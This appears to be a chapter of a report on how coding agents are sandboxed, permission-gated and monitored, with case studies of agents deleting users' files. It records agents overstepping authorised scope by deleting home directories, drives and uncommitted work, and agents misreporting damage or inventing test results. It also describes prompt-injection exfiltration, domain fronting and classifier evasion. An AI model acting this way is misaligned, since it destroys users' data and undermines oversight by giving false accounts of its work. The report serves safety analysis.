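With a read-only mount, the receipts agent could add up the total but could not remove duplicates or save a spreadsheet in the folder. With a read-write mount that blocks deletion, it could save the spreadsheet, but the user would have to remove the duplicates. That mode gives less protection than its name may suggest, because an agent that can write to a file can presumably replace its contents. A careful user might mount the original receipts read-only and give the agent a second, writable folder for its results.

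Symbolic links can bypass limits on paths. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location on the disk, and programs that open the link normally open that location instead. Suppose the Receipts folder contains a link called "2025" that points to the user's tax folder. The path `Receipts/2025/return.pdf` begins with "Receipts", so a harness that checks only the text of the path would allow it. The operating system would then follow the link and open the tax return.

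The harness therefore has to work out where a path really leads before checking whether that location is in a permitted folder. Anthropic recommends this order to other developers. Landlock avoids the problem because the kernel applies the rules after following any symbolic links.

### The egress proxy

A sandbox that allows some network access needs a way to decide which connections to allow. Claude Code uses a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. The proxy runs on the user's machine but outside the sandbox. On Linux, the sandboxed command runs in a network namespace with no outside connection and can reach the network only through a local channel to the proxy. On a Mac, Seatbelt by default blocks all connections except those to the proxy.

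Suppose a command tries to download a program for reading PDFs:

1. The command asks the proxy to connect it to a named host.
2. The proxy compares the name with the user's approved list, which starts empty.
3. If the name is missing, Claude Code usually asks the user. An organisation can have it refuse automatically.
4. If the name is approved, the proxy looks up its numerical address. It refuses if the address belongs to the user's own machine, or to a service that hands out credentials inside a cloud data centre.
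5. Otherwise it makes the connection and passes the data through.

Programs that can't use a proxy, including most database clients, fail even when their host is on the list.

By default the proxy can read the host's name but not the encrypted contents. Anthropic cautions that a command may be able to give an approved name and reach a different host behind it, a technique called domain fronting. Approving a large site such as github.com is also risky, because a hijacked agent could upload private files to an attacker's account there.

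The theft of files through Cowork, described in the previous section, worked in much the same way. Anthropic now thinks of approving a domain as giving permission to do anything that domain makes possible. The credential check it added as a fix runs in a second proxy inside the virtual machine, because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program.

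### Why file and network limits depend on each other

Claude Code's default settings rely heavily on limiting network access to protect files, because shell commands can read almost any file, including the user's SSH key. A user who approves a broad domain therefore weakens the protection of every readable file, probably without realizing it.

The network limit also depends on the file limit. Claude Code has a setting that removes the file limits but keeps the network limits. Anthropic warns that a command could then edit the shell's startup files or Claude Code's own settings to gain more access the next time something runs. Claude Code doesn't let a project's settings turn off the file limits because of this risk and because a stranger may have written the project.

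Some local channels bypass both limits. Programs on the same machine often communicate through Unix sockets, which look like files but connect to running services. One of these sockets controls Docker, which can start a container with access to the whole disk, so letting a sandboxed command use that socket in effect gives it access to the entire computer.

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles for Codex that set both which files a command may use and which destinations it may contact. A user can therefore choose a narrower profile for a task that only needs to read.

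### Keeping credentials outside

Cowork kept the user's login details in the computer's own password store, so commands in the virtual machine never received them and couldn't leak them. The virtual machine instead got a limited token for each session, which Anthropic could cancel separately.

Claude Code on the web, which runs on Anthropic's servers, applies the same idea to Git. Anthropic gives the Git program inside the sandbox a credential that works only with a special proxy, so someone who stole it could not use it to log in to GitHub. When the agent tries to publish its changes, the proxy checks that they are going to the branch, or line of work, that the user chose for the session. Then it attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

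On the user's own machine, sandboxed commands inherit any credentials stored in environment variables, which are settings that programs pass to one another. Claude Code can now mask these credentials by giving the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value when a request goes to an approved host. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, and that decryption is still an experimental feature. The user also has to list each credential to mask.

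These methods prevent theft of the credential, but the agent can still use it for whatever the proxy permits. For example, an agent that never sees the user's email password can still send a foolish message if a connector lets it send mail.

### Defaults in six harnesses

Most people keep a program's default settings, so these matter as much as the design. Zhong and colleagues compared the default settings of six coding harnesses. The table shows their findings for the shell command sandbox and for the built-in file tools, which follow separate rules.

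| Harness | Sandbox for shell commands | Mechanism | Built-in tools inside the project | Built-in tools outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until the user turns it on | bubblewrap | Ask before writing | Ask |
| Codex | On, with fallback | Landlock | Allow | Ask before reading, refuse writing |
| OpenCode | None | None | Allow | Ask |
| Gemini CLI | Off until the user turns it on | Docker | Ask before writing | Refuse |
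| Cursor | On, with fallback | Landlock | Allow | Allow |
| VS Code Copilot | Off until the user turns it on | bubblewrap | Ask before writing | Refuse |

By default, the three harnesses with an optional sandbox ask before they write to the project, so they depend on the user's attention. Codex and Cursor turn the sandbox on and let the agent edit the project freely. OpenCode also allows free edits but has no sandbox, only a short list of rules for shell commands.

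Codex and Cursor have similar entries in the sandbox column but differ a good deal in what they protect. A sandbox around the shell does not stop a built-in tool from overwriting a file elsewhere on the disk. Codex's built-in tools block writes outside the project, while Cursor's allow them except to a list of blocked paths, which Zhong and colleagues describe as best-effort.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's current guide. Codex's is still on by default, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* confirms that network access stays off unless the user enables it. Codex's Linux mechanism seems to have changed. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described Landlock combined with seccomp, a kernel feature that blocks chosen requests from a program, but OpenAI now tells Linux users to install bubblewrap. The other four rows describe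 the versions that Zhong and colleagues examined, and later versions may differ.

Even when the sandbox is turned on, Claude Code by default runs commands without it if a component is missing or the platform is unsupported. A separate setting prevents Claude Code from starting in these cases. Anthropic suggests that users test the sandbox by asking Claude to create a file in the home directory, which should normally fail.

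Companies can take these choices away from individual employees. Anthropic lets administrators require the sandbox on every machine, and *Running Codex safely* describes the centrally managed settings, network rules and logs that OpenAI uses for its own work with Codex.

### Running a blocked command outside

Sandboxes block legitimate work often enough that developers provide a way around them. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include cases where sandboxes stopped test suites, software builds and the use of graphics processors. When the sandbox blocks a command in Codex or Cursor, the harness offers to run the command again without the sandbox.

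Claude Code has a similar fallback once the user turns on the sandbox. When a command fails, the model receives the error and may resubmit the command with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter. In manual mode, the user must approve the retry. In auto mode, a second model decides whether to allow it, and in the mode that skips permission checks, the command runs without approval.

An earlier approval can also allow a command to run outside the sandbox. A user who has told Claude Code to always allow `curl`, a program that transfers data over the internet, has also approved running it unsandboxed, though they may well have thought they were only avoiding repeated permission prompts.

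The rerun gives the command all the user's privileges, even if it needed only one more folder. This is partly because Bubblewrap and Docker fix what a command can see when it starts, and Landlock can't relax its limits on a running program. The harness therefore has to restart the command to give it more access, and removing the sandbox is the simplest way to make sure the command works.

A Claude Code user can make a narrower exception by allowing a single folder or host, which takes effect for the next command. In auto mode, Claude can name the hosts that a command needs, and if the second model approves, the proxy allows access to them for that command only. Users can also disable the unsandboxed rerun, but some commands will then fail.

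Design documents describe what each of these settings should do, but it takes records of real use to establish how many people turn on an optional sandbox, how often they approve a rerun outside it, and whether a rule is strict enough. A user who approves every rerun gets little protection from even a well-built sandbox. Cowork's proxy enforced its list correctly, but the list wasn't strict enough to keep the files from reaching the attacker.

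## What deployed sandboxes and approval prompts have shown

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Both numbers are self-reported, as is most of the evidence on how approval prompts and sandboxes work in practice.

### Why 93% is not the approval rate for harmful actions

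An approval rate doesn't measure how well users catch harmful requests, because most prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval. Suppose an agent asks permission 1,000 times, 10 of the requests are harmful, and the user approves 930, or 93%. The user might have refused all 10 harmful requests and 60 harmless ones, or approved all 10 harmful requests and refused 70 harmless ones.

To measure how often people approve harmful requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

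The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so people working on their own files may well be more careful. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being evaluated. The decline within sessions is probably more informative than the 13.6% figure, since the stakes were low throughout.

### How users avoid the prompts

Anthropic says that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, describes the same problem among Cursor users and writes that it gets worse when programmers run several agents at once and have to switch between their prompts.

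Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance.

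These rules can be much broader than they look. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` lets the agent run anything it can write in Python, including a program that deletes files. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had this rule. They also found a settings file that always let Codex launch a second copy of itself with the safeguards off.

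Experienced Claude Code users auto-approve the agent's actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more. New users use full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an earlier Anthropic study. Blockchain News reports that the share exceeds 40% among users with 750 sessions, and that interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%.

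Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from checking each step to intervening when the agent goes off course. That works only if they notice in time, and interrupting the agent can't bring back a file it has already deleted. The figures also may not show how experience changes supervision, because people who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it.

### Fewer prompts inside a sandbox

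A sandbox can reduce approval fatigue by removing the need for most prompts. In Anthropic's internal use, Claude Code's operating-system sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones. These percentages don't show which sandbox is better, because the two products required approval for different actions to begin with.

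Neither figure measures harm. If an agent deletes the only copy of a receipt inside its workspace without asking, that counts towards the 84% just as a harmless command does. Fewer prompts make users safer if the sandbox limits the damage from unprompted actions and people read the remaining prompts more carefully, but neither company reports whether people read them more carefully.

Cursor's developers also found that agents kept retrying blocked commands without requesting more access. They changed the error message to name the restriction responsible and, in some cases, to recommend asking for more permissions. Agents then recovered much better, although each request for permissions can mean another prompt for the user. By February 2026, after a three-month rollout, a third of requests on supported platforms ran in Cursor's sandbox.

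### How auto mode replaces some approvals

Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code on March 24, 2026, according to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*. In this mode, a classifier model decides whether to allow or block many of the actions that a user would otherwise review. By November it was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

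Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

1. Actions that only read or search run immediately, as do actions the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to allow any program.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run without a check.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

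The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks each action, erring towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons through the same material and may overturn the decision. If the block stands, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

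The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results because hostile text usually arrives in them. A separate check scans the results and warns the agent about suspected injections.

Whether an action should be blocked depends largely on whether the user authorised that specific action. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode should block that deletion because the job might belong to someone else.

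The exemption for edits inside the project makes more sense for code than for other files. Anthropic exempts these edits because programmers can review them through version control, which keeps a history of changes. A folder of receipts usually has no such history. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

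OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, called Auto-review, uses a second agent to judge only actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode. The reviewer rejected seven, and Codex had to stop and ask in only three of those cases.

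The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks actions users would allow, but it is weak evidence of safety if those users approved requests as readily as Claude Code's users do. The reviewer also does not check deletions inside the workspace, because they happen entirely within the sandbox.

### How much auto mode misses

Anthropic tested the first version on three sets of actions. To measure false alarms, it used 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, of which the classifier blocked 0.4%. The classifier caught about 83% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. It also caught about 94% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

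The first stage alone would have missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer false alarms.

Catching 83% leaves considerable risk if an agent oversteps repeatedly. If it attempts five overeager actions and the classifier's decisions are independent, the chance that none slips through is:

0.83⁵ ≈ 0.39

So there is about a 61% chance that at least one dangerous action gets past the classifier, assuming its decisions are independent. They probably aren't. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A classifier that misreads a request once may well misread it again in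 the same session. The misses would then be concentrated in fewer sessions, and the chance of a session with none would be higher than 39%, though never above 83%.

The 83% is uncertain, because about nine misses in 52 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%.

Anthropic later ran the classifier on the dangerous commands from the tester study. Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed, and 110 got past both. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. Outside Anthropic, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for work on software infrastructure, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was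 not.

| Test of auto mode | Reported by | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted commands | Anthropic | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after the changes | Anthropic | 7% |
| Actions from 128 ambiguous requests | Ji and colleagues | 81% |

Ji and colleagues don't think their 81% contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different tasks. More than a third of the actions in their test were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never receives. Even among the 160 actions it did evaluate, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. The classifier seems to do much worse when the user's instructions leave the limits unclear, as ordinary requests often do.

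*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) compared auto mode with no approval at all. On 682 coding tasks, the agent caused harm in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without it. On a second set of tasks, where the harm was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%. The command looked harmless in these tasks, so a classifier that read only the text had little evidence of the harm. The study used models from companies other than Anthropic for both the agent and the classifier, so its results test the design of auto mode more than Claude's performance.

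Results for prompt injection look better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its agents, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded. However, Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and real attackers can adapt to their target. On a different benchmark, Anthropic reported that single attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, rising to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

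Willison (2026) responded to the 720 failed attempts by asking for more independent confirmation. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger got past auto mode later in August, in most of a small number of trials.

### Failures that the developers disclosed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings at startup, and those settings could run a command before the question "Do you trust this folder?" appeared. Claude Code now reads the settings only after the user accepts. Anthropic advises other developers to treat a newly opened project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

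After files were stolen through a domain on Cowork's approved list, Anthropic observed that a network proxy it had built itself had failed, while widely used components, such as the hypervisor and gVisor, had held up across its products. OpenAI also restricts which destinations Codex can reach when the company uses it internally, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

In the February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into running a prompt that stole credentials, and Claude's own safeguards almost always failed. Anthropic says these safeguards check for departures from what the user wants, and the user appeared to want the harmful action. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, found a similar weakness in auto mode, which allowed every call the researchers presented when the instruction was in the user's own message.

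Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would reliably have stopped the theft. By August it had also added data exfiltration to a category of actions that auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve. This rule might have blocked the last step, but Anthropic reports no result for the February prompt under it.

When companies' security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why their monitoring software could not see inside its virtual machine. Anthropic advises other developers to plan for this objection early.

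Test agents at two laboratories also broke into real outside systems in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Anthropic's agents broke into systems at three organisations, according to Anadolu Agency. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

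### The limits of usage records

Usage records cover real work on a scale that outside researchers can't match. They showed habits that a short experiment could easily miss, such as the spread of broad approval rules. But they usually lack a control group, so they rarely show whether a safeguard had an effect.

In May and June 2026, Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode by examining sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as the deletion of rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

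Auto mode may have prevented some of that harm, but users chose their own modes. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious harm. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the share of serious ones would fall even if their number stayed the same.

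Most of these figures also come from posts that introduce or promote a feature. Anthropic's account of its own failures is more credible because the company had little to gain from publishing it, but outsiders can't tell what it left out. None of these posts reports how often agents delete files users wanted to keep, so the evidence on that comes mainly from users who lost files.

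## Reports of agents deleting files

Most accounts of files lost to agents come from programmers, who post on a forum or file a bug report with the agent's developer. The most useful accounts include the command the agent ran, because a reader can often use it to work out what happened without relying on the user's or the agent's interpretation.

Two commands come up repeatedly in these reports. On a Mac or a Linux machine, `rm` deletes files. Adding `-r` makes it delete folders and everything in them, and `-f` turns off confirmation prompts. The Windows equivalent is `rmdir /s /q`, where `/s` includes the folder's contents and `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt. Neither command moves anything to the Trash or the Recycle Bin, so the user can't restore the files from there.

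### Home directories and the tilde

In December 2025, a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old repository, the folder that holds a software project and its history. The user's post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, includes the command that did the damage:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are ordinary project folders. The fourth, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's home directory, which contains nearly all of their personal files. The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, replaces this shorthand with the full path before `rm` starts. So `rm` received something like this:

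`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ /Users/name/`

The `rm` command treated the fourth path, `~/`, the same way as the other three. That path is the user's home directory, which included the Desktop, the Documents folder and the Keychain, where macOS keeps passwords. The user found the command by giving Claude the log, and Willison (2025) posted Claude's explanation the next day. Nobody has established why the agent added `~/`.

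The user was still asking whether the files could be recovered. Docker, which uses this story to promote its own sandbox, writes that they could not, because the Mac's solid-state drive had already erased the freed space. In a Hacker News discussion, *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, some readers doubted that the deletion had happened. One commenter quoted the user as saying they had run Claude Code in "yolo mode", which skips approval prompts.

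A bug report from ten days earlier describes almost the same loss with a different cause. According to Docker, Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell again replaced the tilde with the home directory's path. The command `rm -rf './~'` would have deleted the right folder, because the shell does not expand a quoted tilde.

In October 2025, developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had run `rm -rf` from the root, the top of the file system. The agent deleted every file his account owned, and his log contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders, which belonged to other accounts. Docker attributes the deletion to a path that expanded unexpectedly, but Zhong and colleagues note that the log did not include the exact command, so the cause remains a guess. According to Docker, Wolak had not turned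 off approval prompts.

A sandbox limited to the repository would have protected the rest of the home directory in all three cases, but `rm` could still have emptied the repository if it was inside the home directory.

### Drives wiped on Windows

On Windows, an agent's command may pass through several programs before it runs. The harness might give it to PowerShell, which starts an older shell called cmd, which then runs `rmdir`. These programs have different rules for quotation marks and backslashes. Many programming languages treat `\"` as a literal quotation mark, but cmd treats the backslash as an ordinary character, and a backslash on its own means the root of the current drive. A badly quoted command can therefore delete much more than the agent intended.

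The best-documented case comes from a user of the coding program Cursor, who published log evidence in *[Windows] Agent Shell*. An agent had finished converting some Excel files and wanted to delete one temporary folder. It ran:

`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\""`

The deletion spread to the root of the D: drive. The Windows journal of file changes recorded about 210,201 deletions in roughly 40 seconds. The user attributes the spread to the combination of a backslash before the closing quotation mark and a shell running inside the folder it was supposed to delete, though that diagnosis may be wrong in some detail. The agent noticed that the temporary folder still existed and concluded that the cleanup had failed, although the error messages already listed folders at the root of the drive.

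Google's coding program Antigravity wiped a developer's D: drive after being asked to clear a project's temporary cache files. It was running in Turbo mode, which skips confirmations, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*. Recovery software couldn't restore the lost media. Zhong and colleagues include the developer's Reddit post in their study and attribute the loss to mishandled quotation marks in an `rmdir /s /q` command.

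In July 2026, another Antigravity user lost the contents of their C: drive and described the loss in *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum. The user had been downloading journals in bulk. After a minor error, they told the agent to stop, delete the working folders from that session and start again. The agent later reported that it had run `rmdir /s /q \`, which targets the root of the drive.

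That user's account of the incident changed during the thread. They first called the loss total and irreversible, then reported recovering most of their files from the cloud. They also first blamed settings that let the agent run commands unsupervised, but later described repeatedly granting permission because the work had been going well, so it is unclear whether the agent asked before running the command that deleted the files. If it did, this was a case of approval fatigue.

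Codex users have reported similar losses. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user told Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project. The user did not notice that it was working through the whole C: drive until permission errors appeared, and lost about 700 GB. Another contributor to the same thread lost about 240 GB after asking Codex to move downloaded source code from C: to D:, where their Downloads folder was also stored. A third gave Codex full access and asked it to "clean" a repository and remove "junk". They lost only one small folder outside the project, and suspected that the vague wording was to blame.

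*Deleting all files from a disk using an agent* reports that a Cursor user lost 1 TB of work files when the agent tried to delete an oddly named folder. The CyberSec Guru reports that the director of a project that makes 3D records of historic inscriptions in Bengaluru asked Claude Code to clear an application's cache, and a quoting error destroyed some of the project's data. The model was Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, so newer models still make this kind of mistake.

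### Links to live files

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to software for analysing historical stock-options data. The agent was supposed to work on copies and leave the original files alone, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The first ten repairs went well. The last required a fresh copy of a test environment called the "mirror", so the agent had to delete the old copy first.

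The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that leads to another folder, much like the symbolic links described earlier. These junctions led to the developer's live files. Volný's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* and the other news accounts describe roughly this sequence:

1. The agent wrote a Python script to delete the old mirror.
2. It included a safeguard to keep the script from following symbolic links.
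3. The safeguard didn't stop the script at the junctions, which Windows treats as a different kind of link.
4. The script went through the junctions and deleted the files it found on the other side.

The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 48,218 of them live. That is more than 500 files a second, too fast for a person to notice and interrupt. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes the flaw slightly differently, as a safeguard that missed nested folders, though both descriptions could be true.

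The script also destroyed most of the project's Git repository. Git keeps a list of filenames, called the index, separately from the objects that hold the files' contents. The index survived and still listed 7,221 paths, but the script had deleted the objects, so Git could not restore the files. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) points out that a repository on the same disk is not an independent backup. The developer admitted having no proper backup elsewhere.

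All of these news accounts rely on one Reddit post, since deleted, and TechRadar qualifies its headline with "allegedly". But the failure is plausible and has apparently happened before. *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, by the programmer yurukusa, lists an earlier GitHub report in which `rm -rf` followed Windows junctions and deleted the whole `C:\Users` directory.

A sandbox would have helped only if it had confined the script to the mirror and checked where each junction led. If its workspace had been the whole project, including the live files, the script could have deleted them without breaking any of the sandbox's rules.

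### Mistakes inside the project

An agent can also delete a project's files without leaving the project folder. In one GitHub report, Claude Code tried to clear a subfolder of old builds with `rm -rf *`, which deletes everything in the current folder. After the user interrupted the agent, the shell was no longer in that subfolder, and the command emptied the project's top folder instead.

Another user lost more than 76 commits, or saved versions, after Claude Code ran `rm -rf` in the main folder instead of the build folder. The deletion included the `.git` folder that stored the commits, and the user had not copied them to another machine. According to Zhong and colleagues, the agent then discarded all the code again while trying to recover it.

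An agent can also run a correct command as part of a bad plan. According to yurukusa's list, Claude moved about 1,500 files into a subfolder in April 2026 and then deleted the parent folder, destroying 50 GB. An agent tidying the Receipts folder could do the same by moving the originals to `Receipts/Sorted` and then deleting `Receipts`.

*Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* describes a case in which Codex tried to delete a small temporary folder through PowerShell and cmd, and the contents of the whole workspace disappeared. The user suspects that the folder's name was lost between PowerShell and cmd, so `rmdir` acted on the current folder instead. The command ran for about 14 seconds before timing out, which is a long time for a small folder.

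Agents can also destroy work without using a deletion command. In Git, `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to a saved version, called a commit, and discards any uncommitted changes. One Claude Code user had several agents working on a project when one of them ran this command and erased two days of uncommitted work. Version control protects committed work well, but agents often do damage before anyone has committed the work.

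### Office files

Soon after Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026, investor Nick Davidov used it to organise his wife's desktop. According to Docker, he gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. It used terminal commands, so the photos never went to the Trash. Davidov got them back because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days and he noticed in time.

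Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine at that time, and the virtual machine presumably worked as designed, since Cowork needed access to the files on the desktop to reorganise them as Davidov had asked. The photos' only protection was his instruction about temporary files.

Cloud storage can also contribute to file loss. To save space, iCloud may keep a file's contents on Apple's servers and leave only an empty placeholder on the disk. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which Cowork copied a set of these placeholders, each 0 bytes long, and then deleted the originals. The user lost 110 sensitive legal documents. Checking the copies' sizes before deleting the originals would have revealed the problem.

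Another user asked Claude Code to reorganise a folder of teaching materials and archive anything it couldn't categorise. It deleted those files instead, and the user lost years of work. In November 2026, an agent deleted lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor, but he recovered them from a cloud copy.

An agent's responsibility for the loss of a Swedish television edit in October 2026 is disputed, because the broadcaster blamed human error. A person who selects the wrong folder can cause the same damage as an agent, and without a log, outsiders can't tell which did it.

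### The study of 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues looked for patterns in 290 public reports, which cover overwritten and leaked files as well as deletions. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. The reports involve 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers excluded cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, and tried to exclude repeated reports of the same event.

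The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits that demonstrated a working attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. To classify causes and effects, they first labelled 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined their definitions.

The table covers the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out reports that did not contain the relevant information.

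| | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Overwrote files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where the harm occurred | Outside the project 42% |
| How the agent reacted | Carried on unaware 68%, apologised 21%, made false claims 11% |
| When the user noticed | At once 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Whether recovery was possible | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, not fully 40% |

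Overwriting was slightly more common than deletion, though it receives much less press coverage. Agents replaced working code with placeholders, replaced real data with invented data, or cut files to zero bytes. The file still exists under the same name, so the user may not notice the damage for some time.

Agents also admit damage less often than the famous cases suggest. The Antigravity agents apologised at length, and Claude Code told the stock-options developer at once that it had broken something. But in the study, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, like the Cursor agent that treated its cleanup as unsuccessful. One agent declared that no problems had occurred right after it erased a file, and others made up test results or recovery steps. Users therefore can't rely on the agent to report the damage and have to check the files themselves.

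Of the 40% of losses that were not fully recoverable, a little over half were total. Total losses typically involved personal files without a backup, while partial losses included work not yet committed to Git. Easy recoveries often took a single Git command.

Nearly a quarter of the 207 cases are exploits rather than accidents, mostly carried out by people looking for security flaws. These exploits particularly affect the figures for leaked secrets. The 8% of cases that the user never noticed also come from security researchers, who typically demonstrated the silent theft of login details. The figures for leaked secrets and unnoticed cases are therefore a poor guide to what goes wrong in ordinary use.

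### Causes in the model, the harness and the user's review

Zhong and colleagues examined the causes of all 290 reports and found that the model contributed to 168, the harness to 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions to 105. The counts add up to more than 290 because one report can have several causes. The Mac deletion would probably count under all three if the user had really turned off approval prompts, because the model added `~/`, the harness let the command reach the home directory, and nobody reviewed the command.

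| Role | Reports | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action 130, instruction not followed 56, prompt injection 21 |
| Harness | 218 | Failed safeguard 147, policy unsuited to the task 130 |
| User review | 105 | Automatic approval 80, uninformative prompt 31 |

The stray tilde and the misplaced backslash are both incorrect tool use, which accounts for only 27 of the 130 wrong actions. In 76 reports, the model pursued the wrong goal, for instance by deleting files it was supposed to rename. In another 50, it understood the task but went too far. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Better handling of quotation marks would prevent some severe losses but not most of these errors.

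Instructions often failed as well. In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction that was still in its context, and in 28, context compaction had removed the instruction. A few reports involved both. Some users had written long lists of rules. One had a 400-line rules file and 24 automatic checks but still documented five recurring kinds of violation.

Many failures occurred because the harness treated the same action differently depending on which tool the agent used. In 77 reports, the harness restricted its own file tools, but the agent could get the same result through the shell. In 52, a filter checked the text of a command but missed its effect. In 41, a sandbox blocked legitimate work or left valuable files exposed.

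The harness may rank first partly because of where the researchers looked. Most of the reports are GitHub issues, which people generally file to get software fixed, and a harness is easier to fix than a model's judgement. The category is also broad, since almost any model error that destroys a file can be described as one the harness should have stopped.

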